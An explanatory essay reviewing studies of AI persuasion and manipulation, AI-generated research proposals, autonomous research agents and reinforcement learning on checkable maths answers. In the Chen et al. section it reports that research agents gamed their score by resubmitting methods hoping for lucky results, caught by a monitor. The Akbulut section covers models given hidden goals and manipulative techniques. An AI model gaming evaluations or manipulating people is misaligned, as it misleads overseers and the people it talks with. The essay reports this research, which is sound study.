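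*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring what prediction contributes to persuasion. The researchers had 76,977 adults in the UK talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to change their mind, and rated the statement again. The researchers measured the effect as the difference in average final rating between these people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

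Commercial chatbots differ in both size and post-training, so comparing them can't show which of the two affects how persuasive they are. The researchers therefore took freely available models ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights and trained them all further on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations. This training taught the models to chat but wasn't designed to make them persuasive. Any consistent difference between them must then come from pretraining, either directly or because models with more pretraining learned more from the same conversations.

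The measure of scale was the computing used in pretraining, C, which for these models is about six operations per weight for each training token. The largest model used about 5,000 times as much as the smallest. Each tenfold increase made the models 1.83 points more persuasive, with a 95 percent interval of 1.42 to 2.25, so the expected gain from moving to a larger model is

gain ≈ 1.83 × log₁₀(C₂/C₁)

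or about 6.8 points between the smallest model and the largest.

None of these models had been trained on whether anyone changed their mind, so their ability to persuade came from imitation. Even so, a Llama model with 8 billion weights moved people by about 6 points. This is good evidence against the strong conclusion when the persuasion is modest, meaning that someone else chooses the goal and the model can draw on published arguments. But the comparison measures only the effect of additional pretraining, not how much of a model's total persuasiveness comes from pretraining and how much from chat training.

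### What feedback and instructions add

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two kinds of post-training for persuasion. In one, the models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. The other used a reward model, a second network that scores possible replies. They trained this network, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 conversations to predict how much people's opinions would change. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model picked the one with the highest score.

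These are the average gains from several changes, each measured separately:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in pretraining, with the same chat training | 1.83 |
| Imitating successful conversations | 0.26 (could be zero) |
| Letting a reward model pick the replies | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |
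| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

The imitation and reward model rows cover freely available models. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points from the reward model, perhaps because it had less varied replies to choose from.

The reward model did not change the persuading model's weights. The persuading model could already write the more persuasive replies, but selecting them required information about outcomes. This is consistent with the doubt about missing outcomes, as is the failure of imitation. A successful conversation contains many sentences that did not contribute to its success, and a model trained to imitate it learns to reproduce those sentences too.

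The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be about the same size, so the gap between them probably comes from OpenAI's post-training. That gap is larger than the 3.19 points the researchers' overall trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing. Post-training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and prompting up to 27 percent.

The University of Oxford (2025), announcing the study's publication in *Science*, quotes Hackenburg as saying that very small models can be made "as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". The 8-billion-weight Llama matched the older GPT-4o, at about 9 points, with help from the reward model, a version of GPT-4o that chose the Llama's replies.

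### The cost in accuracy

Instructing models to use facts worked better than instructing them to tell stories or appeal to the person's moral values. In general, models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Pretraining is well suited to teaching this style of argument because a model predicts text better when it knows facts and the kinds of statistics people cite.

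But many of the claims were false. Fact-checking software, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers in a test, judged 81 percent of claims accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, it judged 62 percent accurate when the instructions called for facts and 78 percent with other instructions. Letting the reward model choose replies lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points in the freely available models.

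The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. A reward for changing minds, like the reward for matching text, does not depend on whether a statement is true.

### Contests with debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. The systems included ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Claude Opus, all with post-training. The AI and human persuaders argued by text for the same ten UK policies, and the people they were trying to persuade did not know whether they were talking to an AI or a person.

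The human side had considerable advantages. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm, and the typical one had held about 10,000 such conversations. The table gives the average change in agreement compared with a control conversation about something else:

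| Persuader | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Debaters | 8.3 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

Among people who had opposed the policy, 48 percent of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the groups of human persuaders. Coaching did not make the debaters more persuasive by a statistically significant amount, although they practised against the AI for eight hours and could see what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 human persuaders tested in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

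The AI's lead came from writing longer replies and sending them faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

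So the AI was about as good as a coached debater at choosing what to say, and it could say far more. That is impressive, but the experiment doesn't suggest the AI had found a strategy the debaters lacked. The rules also slowed the debaters, who couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for an answer. A campaign worker who could paste from a file of good replies might do better than they did.

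People could not tell when they were being misled. The share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the partner had lied or made things up, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. These readers were much less discerning than the judge in Barnett and Besiroglu's method.

The study is a preprint, and its wording has already become more cautious since it first appeared in June 2026. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the June version, which called AI a more capable persuader than the most expert people "we could recruit". The revised version limits the claim to text conversations with the people tested, and adds that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better. The persuaders and their audience were also strangers, so the result may not apply to persuasion by a friend or a doctor.

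### From opinions to donations and signatures

Another experiment in the same preprint measured donations of real money. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers tried to raise money for Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had worked for the charity for seven years. After the conversation, each person could give away any part of a £1 bonus. People gave 21.3 pence more than the control group after talking with Claude, and 6.6 pence more after talking with a canvasser. The gap is large, but giving up part of an unexpected pound is much easier than signing up for a monthly donation.

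In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Telling a model to give facts about the issue was among the best instructions for changing opinions and the worst of eight for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

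Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing, and conclude that opinion studies may be a poor guide to behaviour. The evidence is limited, because they compared only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, and the eight differed little in how many signatures they won. But they offer a plausible explanation, which is that the conversations changed opinions mostly among people who did not yet support the cause, and won signatures mostly from people who already did.

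### Paid readers and fading effects

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to take part, but a political campaign first has to get people's attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) treat this as a separate step in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots*. They ran an advert on Meta's platforms that offered a dollar to anyone who had a conversation with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, fewer than one in a hundred wrote two or more messages.

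Chen and colleagues also found that chatbots were no more persuasive than videos. Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved opinions on immigration by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.35 for a three-minute video of a teacher. In a second experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no advantage over real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds. These results probably understate what chatbots can do. The instructions emphasised listening and building rapport, and in the 2025 experiments on political issues that approach did worse than a simple request to be persuasive. The chatbot also typically wrote fewer than 300 words in the whole conversation, about as many as the AI systems in the contest with debaters wrote in each reply.

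In the same paper, Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video adverts. The comparison depends heavily on their assumption that adverts are only 1 percent as effective in real life as in their experiment. This was the lowest figure any of their 12 experts gave, and they make no such reduction for chatbots. Using the median expert's figure of 14 percent would lower the advert cost to about $7.

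Most of the effect on opinions also fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, typically ten months after the debates about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, an estimate consistent with zero. After about four and a half months, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate to Save the Children.

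An effect of 1.9 points from a single chat ten months earlier is still notable, and it might matter in a close election if millions of people had such chats. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would increase the effect or whether people would tire of them. A campaign also requires deciding whom to approach, when to contact them again and how to answer a rival. In these experiments, the researchers chose the goal and supplied the general method, so the model only had to conduct one conversation well.

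### Tests of manipulation

Some of these experiments involved something close to manipulation but did not measure it. Researchers in the petition study told the models to hide that they were trying to persuade, and Akbulut and colleagues consider being open about that aim part of honest persuasion.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied manipulation directly by testing Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The topics were public policy, investments and food supplements. Some people talked with a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. Others talked with a model with the same kind of hidden goal but instructions not to deceive them or invent misinformation. A control group read cards that favoured one side. The funds and supplements were fictitious, because it would be unethical to talk people into something harmful.

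In the policy conversations, another language model checked the replies for eight techniques, such as appeals to fear, false promises and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of replies from the model with manipulative instructions and in 8.8 percent of replies from the model without them.

The extra manipulation made little difference. On public policy, both versions of the model changed people's opinions more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. On investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening a view that people already leaned towards, but not at reversing a view or getting people to stake money on it. It did reverse more people's preferences between supplements.

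This is roughly what we would expect from the argument against text prediction, since the model could write like a manipulator without gaining much from it. But the experiment had no human manipulators for comparison, and these techniques may be just as weak when a person uses them in a short chat with a stranger. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less change in people's views, but this doesn't prove that they backfire, because the model may have used them when someone was already resisting.

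Manipulation outside the laboratory often depends on trust built over months, or on knowing what a particular person fears. Nobody in this experiment had that kind of relationship with the model. Akbulut and colleagues did not study mental health, companionship or romance, where people are most likely to form such a relationship.

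## Research projects: from a good proposal to a finished study

A research proposal has to persuade reviewers before anyone knows whether the idea works. If training on text teaches a model only to write plausibly, its proposals should impress reviewers but produce disappointing results when carried out. Two linked studies at Stanford University tested this with ideas for AI research. Later studies had AI systems carry out whole projects, from reading the literature to writing the paper. The models in all these studies had post-training, so the results can't show what prediction alone teaches.

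### Ideas that looked more novel

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, to write one proposal each. The proposals had to be about new ways of prompting language models, on one of seven topics such as reducing bias or getting facts right. The writers spent 5.5 hours on average and received $300 each. The five whose proposals got the best reviews received another $1,000.

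They competed against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model from June 2024. For each topic, a program collected up to 120 related papers and had the model write 4,000 short ideas. After the program removed duplicates, the model compared the remaining ideas in pairs to find the best. When the researchers tested this ranking method on pairs of conference submissions rewritten as proposals, the model picked the accepted paper over the rejected one 71.4 percent of the time.

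A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, so that reviewers could not recognise the model's proposals by their prose. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the two kinds apart were right half the time. Finally, 79 experts wrote 298 reviews, scoring the proposals from 1 to 10. The model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The scores for feasibility (6.34 for the model and 6.61 for people) and overall quality (4.85 and 4.68) did not differ significantly.

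This result is some evidence against the typicality doubt, which would lead us to expect ideas that the reviewers had seen many times before. But the model often repeated itself. Only about 200 of its 4,000 ideas on each topic were distinct, even though the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and asked for something different. So the model had a narrow range of usual ideas, which differed from the researchers' usual ideas.

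The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43 percent of their own past ideas. The reviewers also agreed only slightly more often than chance. When Si and colleagues split them into two groups, the groups' choices of the best and worst ideas matched 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Overall scores correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) and hardly at all with feasibility (0.10).

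### The same ideas after a hundred hours of work

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 experienced researchers to carry out ideas from the first study. Each researcher chose preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without knowing whether a person or the model had written it. They carried out 19 human ideas and 24 from the model, spent an average of 103 hours each, and handed in their code and a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the projects, also without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives the average scores for the same ideas before and after the researchers carried them out.

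| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The model's final scores were also lower, but with only 43 projects, those differences could be due to chance. The study is therefore good evidence that the model's ideas looked better as proposals than they turned out to be, but only weak evidence that they were worse than the researchers' ideas.

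Apart from the overall score, the effectiveness score fell the most for the model's ideas. Before the experiments were run, reviewers had to guess whether a method would help, and they often assumed it would. One wrote that a proposal from the model would be exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". Afterwards, reviewers could look at the results. For example, a method called Empathetic Cascading Networks was not markedly better than an ordinary prompt asking for empathy. Reviewers also noticed that comparisons with earlier methods were missing and that some methods needed a lot of computing power, problems they had almost entirely overlooked in the proposals.

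Some of the model's proposals were attractive because they included experiments that were too expensive to run. Six called for human judges, such as native speakers of several languages, but the people carrying out the projects used software instead. When Si and colleagues left those six out, scores for the model's ideas still fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas. The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because results don't change whether an idea is new. Perhaps reviewers recognise an old method more easily when they see it working than when they read a description of it.

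These results fit the missing-outcome doubt well. The model had learned what a promising proposal looks like, but it had no way in the experiment to find out which of its proposals worked. However, the expert reviewers made the same mistake when they read the proposals, so it isn't unique to language models. The selection method may also have contributed, because the model's entries were the ones that looked best out of about 200 on each topic, while each person submitted a single idea. Choosing this way favours ideas that look better than they are, whoever wrote them.

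The design doesn't test whether a model can carry out research, because people did all the work. They also had to leave the proposed method unchanged, whereas a researcher whose first experiment fails would normally revise the method. All the ideas concerned prompting, which takes few resources to test and may not resemble other research. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old, so the size of the gap may be quite different for current models. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with them on a similar scale.

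### AI Scientists and their reviewers

The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana, works without human help. Its first version, in 2024, produced complete papers on AI topics by writing and running its own code. The second version searches through many variants of an experiment. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that three of the system's papers went to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading AI conference. The reviewers did not know who had written them. One paper scored above the acceptance threshold, and the system's developers withdrew it, as they had agreed to do beforehand.

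Another system, Zochi, had a paper accepted to the main programme of ACL 2025, a major conference on language processing, according to its developer, Intology. People helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the conference's reviewers.

These acceptances show that an AI system can produce a paper that reviewers accept as research. But Kirgis and colleagues consider peer review a poor measure of whether the research is good. The AI conference NeurIPS twice had two committees judge the same submissions, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Reviewers have only a few hours, and NeurIPS doesn't expect them to check every line.

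Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If a poor paper has a 10 percent chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 such papers has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one accepted. We at least know that the AI Scientist's makers submitted three papers to the workshop, but we don't know how they chose them.

### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues tried a stricter test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the main question from an unreleased paper, so it could not look up the answer. Researchers who wrote the paper, and had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's work.

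They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about how to describe and control the personalities a language model can take on. The other was about how models that make predictions from tables can be checked for new data that differ from the data they were given. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. It had six days, $3,000 for its running costs, additional computing for experiments, and full web access.

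The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper scored 2 and the data paper scored 1. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, called its experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agent had based its argument on a handful of personality traits, seemingly picked by hand, and on a small set of training data whose size and coverage it hardly justified. In the data paper, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap". Both reviewers complained that the writing was too dense to show what mattered.

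The early stages had gone much better. Both reviewers were impressed by the agent's reading of the literature and said its first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. The agent repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two complete, formatted papers, although both exceeded the page limit. Of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand, nine had expected it to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer prose.

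The problems began when the first hypotheses failed. In the personality project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose an approach after five hours. In the data project, it considered six approaches and dropped all of them within 14 hours, after small tests that could not have shown whether they worked. It then wrote a paper on why the task was impossible, with more than 100 hours left. Both projects ended with over half of the $3,000 unspent.

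The agent also had another copy of the model review its drafts, showing it only the finished paper. This reviewer did not recommend acceptance in any round, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. In response, the agent added caveats and narrowed its claims until the paper was defensible but no longer interesting, rather than designing a better experiment.

The missing-process doubt would lead us to expect this, since published papers seldom mention when researchers gave up on something and started again. Kirgis and colleagues similarly suggest that the agent used its time poorly because it learned from text by and about people. It didn't seem to take into account that it can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. But these are guesses about causes, and the collaborators disagree about whether the agent lacked creativity, lacked judgment or got locked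 into its first conclusions.

The instructions may be partly to blame, because they required a paper and did not allow the agent to report that it had found nothing worth publishing. The bug in the scaffold also forced 14 restarts in the data project and five in the other, and the agent lost some of its memory of the work each time. To check whether the scaffold was responsible, the researchers repeated the data project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. This agent found a more realistic dataset, but it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and again produced an unoriginal paper with experiments too small to support a conclusion.

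Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They have published the reviews so that others can check their interpretation. Still, the faults the reviewers describe, such as drawing a conclusion that doesn't follow from six failed attempts, are not matters of taste and would be errors in a human's paper too.

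### Ten problems with a score

A month later, Anthropic reported a success with the same model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. These included deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training. The agents reduced all ten but didn't eliminate them.

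Five agents worked on each problem at the same time, for up to 48 hours. They started from a literature survey that other agents had written. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it, and trained the small model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result, and the agents could read one another's scores and code before trying again. The rules forbade training on a stronger model's answers, so most of the methods trained the small model on its own outputs.

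Three to five public tests measured each kind of behaviour. On each test the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline)/(optimum − baseline)

Here the baseline is the small model's score before training and the optimum is a perfect score. If a model begins at 60 percent and training raises it to 80 percent, the method has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each test, which for three tests is the cube root of their product. A method that closes half the gap on two tests and none of it on the third has an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving on the easy tests alone. The evaluation program also disqualified methods that clearly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

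The best methods also improved results on a test that the agents never saw, mostly still worked when another AI system questioned the models over several turns, and carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. This makes it unlikely that the agents had only found tricks for particular tests. But the improvements were sometimes modest. In two comparisons on giving in to users, the full system closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap.

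### What the score contributed

Kirgis's and Chen's teams used the same model, so differences in pretraining or post-training can't explain why one kind of project failed and the other succeeded. The teams' scaffolds did differ, and in single trial runs Chen's agents did worse without the shared results or the literature survey. But the score probably mattered most, because it spared Chen's agents much of the work that the other agents had failed at.

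A failed approach got a low score, and the agent began its next attempt in a fresh session with a list of what had worked better. On two of the problems, the agents switched to a different kind of training once it scored higher than their first. Kirgis's agents, by contrast, had to decide for themselves whether a disappointing result meant a bad idea, a weak experiment or a question not worth asking. A score also lets an agent succeed through persistence. Chen's agents tried about 150 methods for each problem and needed only one of them to be good.

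With so many attempts, some of the apparent success is luck. If 150 methods are equally good and their scores have random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 5 points too high on average. Some agents tried to exploit this. A monitoring program and a second check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a better score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The unseen tests guard against this kind of luck, since a lucky score on one test doesn't help on another.

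People had also used a good deal of research judgment to design the score before the agents started. They chose the ten problems, validated the tests, and combined tests that measured the same behaviour in different ways. The combination proved essential because agents that worked towards a single test found methods that did not generalise.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each researcher had up to eight hours to propose a method for the same tests, and Chen's team then carried out the proposals. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven problems that the researchers addressed, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

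But the researchers could not try anything out. On three of the seven problems, no human proposal both scored above zero and passed the check for damage to other abilities, and a researcher would have noticed that after a single trial run. Chen and colleagues accept that this is not a direct comparison. It compares 150 attempts made with feedback to a few made without any, so it shows the value of feedback at least as much as the quality of the agents' ideas.

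A fairer comparison is between agents that started from a researcher's idea and agents that chose their own direction. Over 30 runs of each kind, they did about equally well. For problems like these, an expert's suggestion of where to start added nothing measurable to what the agents could find in the literature. The agents' own choices were conventional. About 98 percent of the methods for making models less likely to give in to users were versions of one approach that already dominated the published work. Forcing the agents to be more original improved the result on one problem and worsened it on another when the AI questioner tested the models.

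In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 percent on a behavioural test, compared with 72 percent for the released model. However, Sonnet 5 was designing data specifically for this test, while Anthropic's usual training has to prepare a model for much more than the test covers.

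In Chen's experiments, a method that only looked good would have received a low score within the hour. Much research on AI safety has no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that agents working on vaguer questions could produce compelling results with serious mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice. A lab might then trust an unsafe system.

### The laboratories' own figures

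AI companies have far more experience of using agents for research than outsiders do, but they decide what to publish about it. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a required success rate. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

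By the middle of August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Eight hours of agent time spent on a failed experiment add as much to the figure as eight hours that lead to a discovery. "Researcher" here covers everyone in the organisation, including people who manage projects or maintain its computing systems.

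Success rates are more informative. OpenAI reports that they generally rose between January and July. But people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, still well short of a few days. An AI system decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases with an uncertain outcome. Research may contain many such cases, because finding out whether a result is right often takes further work.

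Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes progress on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results when given the paper's code and data. Systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test 15 months later. This agrees with what Kirgis's team saw of the agents' engineering.

Anthropic's other figures are harder to interpret. According to gentic.news, which summarised the post, Claude's success rate on the hardest open-ended tasks reached 76 percent in May, and a typical member of the research staff estimated that the newest model had roughly quadrupled their output. Kirgis and colleagues note that a language model judged the open-ended tasks. The output estimate came from a survey, and the testing organisation METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of a similar one. METR's *Updated Review of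 "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an earlier risk report, cited METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Even accurate figures for one part of the work can mislead about the whole. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how people's checking of code became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing so much of it. The company sees this as a case of Amdahl's law. If agents speed up a fraction f of the work by a factor s, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

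1/((1 − f) + f/s)

If writing code and running experiments take up 60 percent of a project's time, and agents do both ten times as fast as people, the project goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if agents did that work instantly, the project would go only 2.5 times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 40 percent.

Outsiders can check little of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from the companies. The companies have commercial reasons to appear advanced, so the unflattering numbers they publish, such as OpenAI's figure for human intervention, are probably more reliable than the flattering ones.

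### Judging results and choosing questions

Models have improved much faster at implementing ideas than at deciding which ideas are worth pursuing or judging the finished work. They were already poor at judging research in 2024, when Si and colleagues had several systems separate the best quarter of their proposals from the worst. The best system was right 53 percent of the time, and a reviewing program built for the first AI Scientist was right 43 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Human reviewers reached only 56 percent, so proposals without results may be too uncertain for anyone to judge well.

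Finished papers are easier to judge, and the AI reviewers in Kirgis's experiment found the main faults. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good. The AI reviews also mixed serious faults with many trivial ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research that found a similar imbalance, in which reviews by language models concentrate on technical correctness, with less focus on novelty than reviews by experts.

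Training on outcomes can improve this kind of judgment, as it did for the system that learned from thousands of past comparisons to predict which of two AI methods would score higher. Chen and colleagues want to build on that work for experiments that take days or weeks, where 150 attempts would be impractical and an agent has to choose which few to make.

Training a model to choose questions is harder, because the value of a question may not become clear for years. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal part of what agents write. But this shows what researchers delegate, and models might be able to do more. The most direct evidence is a comparison by Anthropic, reported by gentic.news, in which models suggested the next step in research sessions. The best model's suggestion beat the human choice 51 percent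 of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. If the comparison is sound, models are improving quickly at small choices within a project. But somebody had already decided what each project was about. Kirgis's agents had to make that kind of decision again when their first ideas failed, and they could not.

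## Mathematical discovery after training on correct answers

AI agents do research much better when a program can score their results. Mathematics suits them especially well because software can mechanically check a numerical answer or a fully written-out proof. Developers now use such checks to train language models and to filter their output. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, people using AI have solved hundreds of long-standing open problems since September 2026. Systems built on language models can therefore make discoveries in mathematics. It is harder to say how much of this ability came from predicting text, because training has moved further from prediction in mathematics than in any other field.

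### Attempt, check, adjust

The best-documented example of training on checkable answers is a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo and colleagues describe first training a version called R1-Zero from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, without any human examples of reasoning. A later edition of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the rewards came from fixed rules.

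In each round of training, the model receives a problem with a known answer and writes a group of attempts (16 in DeepSeek's case), each with its working and a final answer. A program then checks each attempt by comparing the final answer with the correct one for a mathematics problem, or by running the code for a programming problem. The model gets a reward for correct answers and for marking off its working in the required format, but nobody grades the working itself.

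In the third step, the training program compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. If r is the reward for an attempt, m is the group's average reward and s is its standard deviation, the attempt's "advantage" is

A = (r − m)/s

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1 point each, and the rest earn 0. Then m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The optimizer makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these advantages. A penalty keeps the model from changing too much from an earlier version of itself.

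A correct attempt may contain useless sentences, which get the same credit as the good ones. But useless sentences also appear in wrong attempts, where they lose credit, so much of this credit cancels out over thousands of problems. Training that only imitates successful examples lacks this correction, which may be why it helped the models that learned from persuasive conversations so little.

If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 2 percent chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in 28 percent of groups of 16, but a model with a one-in-a-million chance will almost never succeed. This kind of training therefore depends heavily on what the base model can already do.

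R1-Zero's accuracy on a difficult American math competition for school students rose from about 16 percent to more than 70 percent. Its written reasoning also became longer, and it began to recheck its steps, although the rules did not require this. The rules rewarded correct answers but not clear explanations, and the reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

To make the output of R1, the released model, easier to read, DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of reasoning written in a conversational style. It then repeated the reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. Next, it trained the model on about 800,000 samples, including the best of the model's own answers. A final round of reinforcement learning also rewarded answers people would prefer. Because R1 combines prediction, imitation and reinforcement learning, R1-Zero is the cleaner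 test of what training on checkable answers adds.

### How much the base model could already do

A jump from 16 to 70 percent looks like a new ability. But the base model might already have been able to solve most of the problems, only not reliably. Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) by giving base models and their trained versions many attempts at each problem. A problem counts as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct, a measure called pass@k. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

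pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 2 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt will probably fail if it gets only one. If it gets 256 independent attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99 percent.

The trained models did better with one attempt or a few, but the base models overtook them with many attempts. This happened across several families of models and in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. To see how it can happen, suppose a base model has a 2 percent chance of solving each of 90 problems and no chance on another ten. Training raises its chance to 90 percent on 70 of those 90 problems and lowers it to zero on the other 20. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 63 on average and the base model about two. With 256 attempts, the trained model solves 70 and the base model 89 or 90.

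Training made the models more reliable on problems they had often solved before, but they no longer solved some that they had solved only rarely. A low temperature had a similar effect on the chess networks. Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that the base models assigned to the trained models' working, and concluded that the base models could already have produced it. In their view, the trained models' reasoning ability comes from the base models and cannot exceed theirs.

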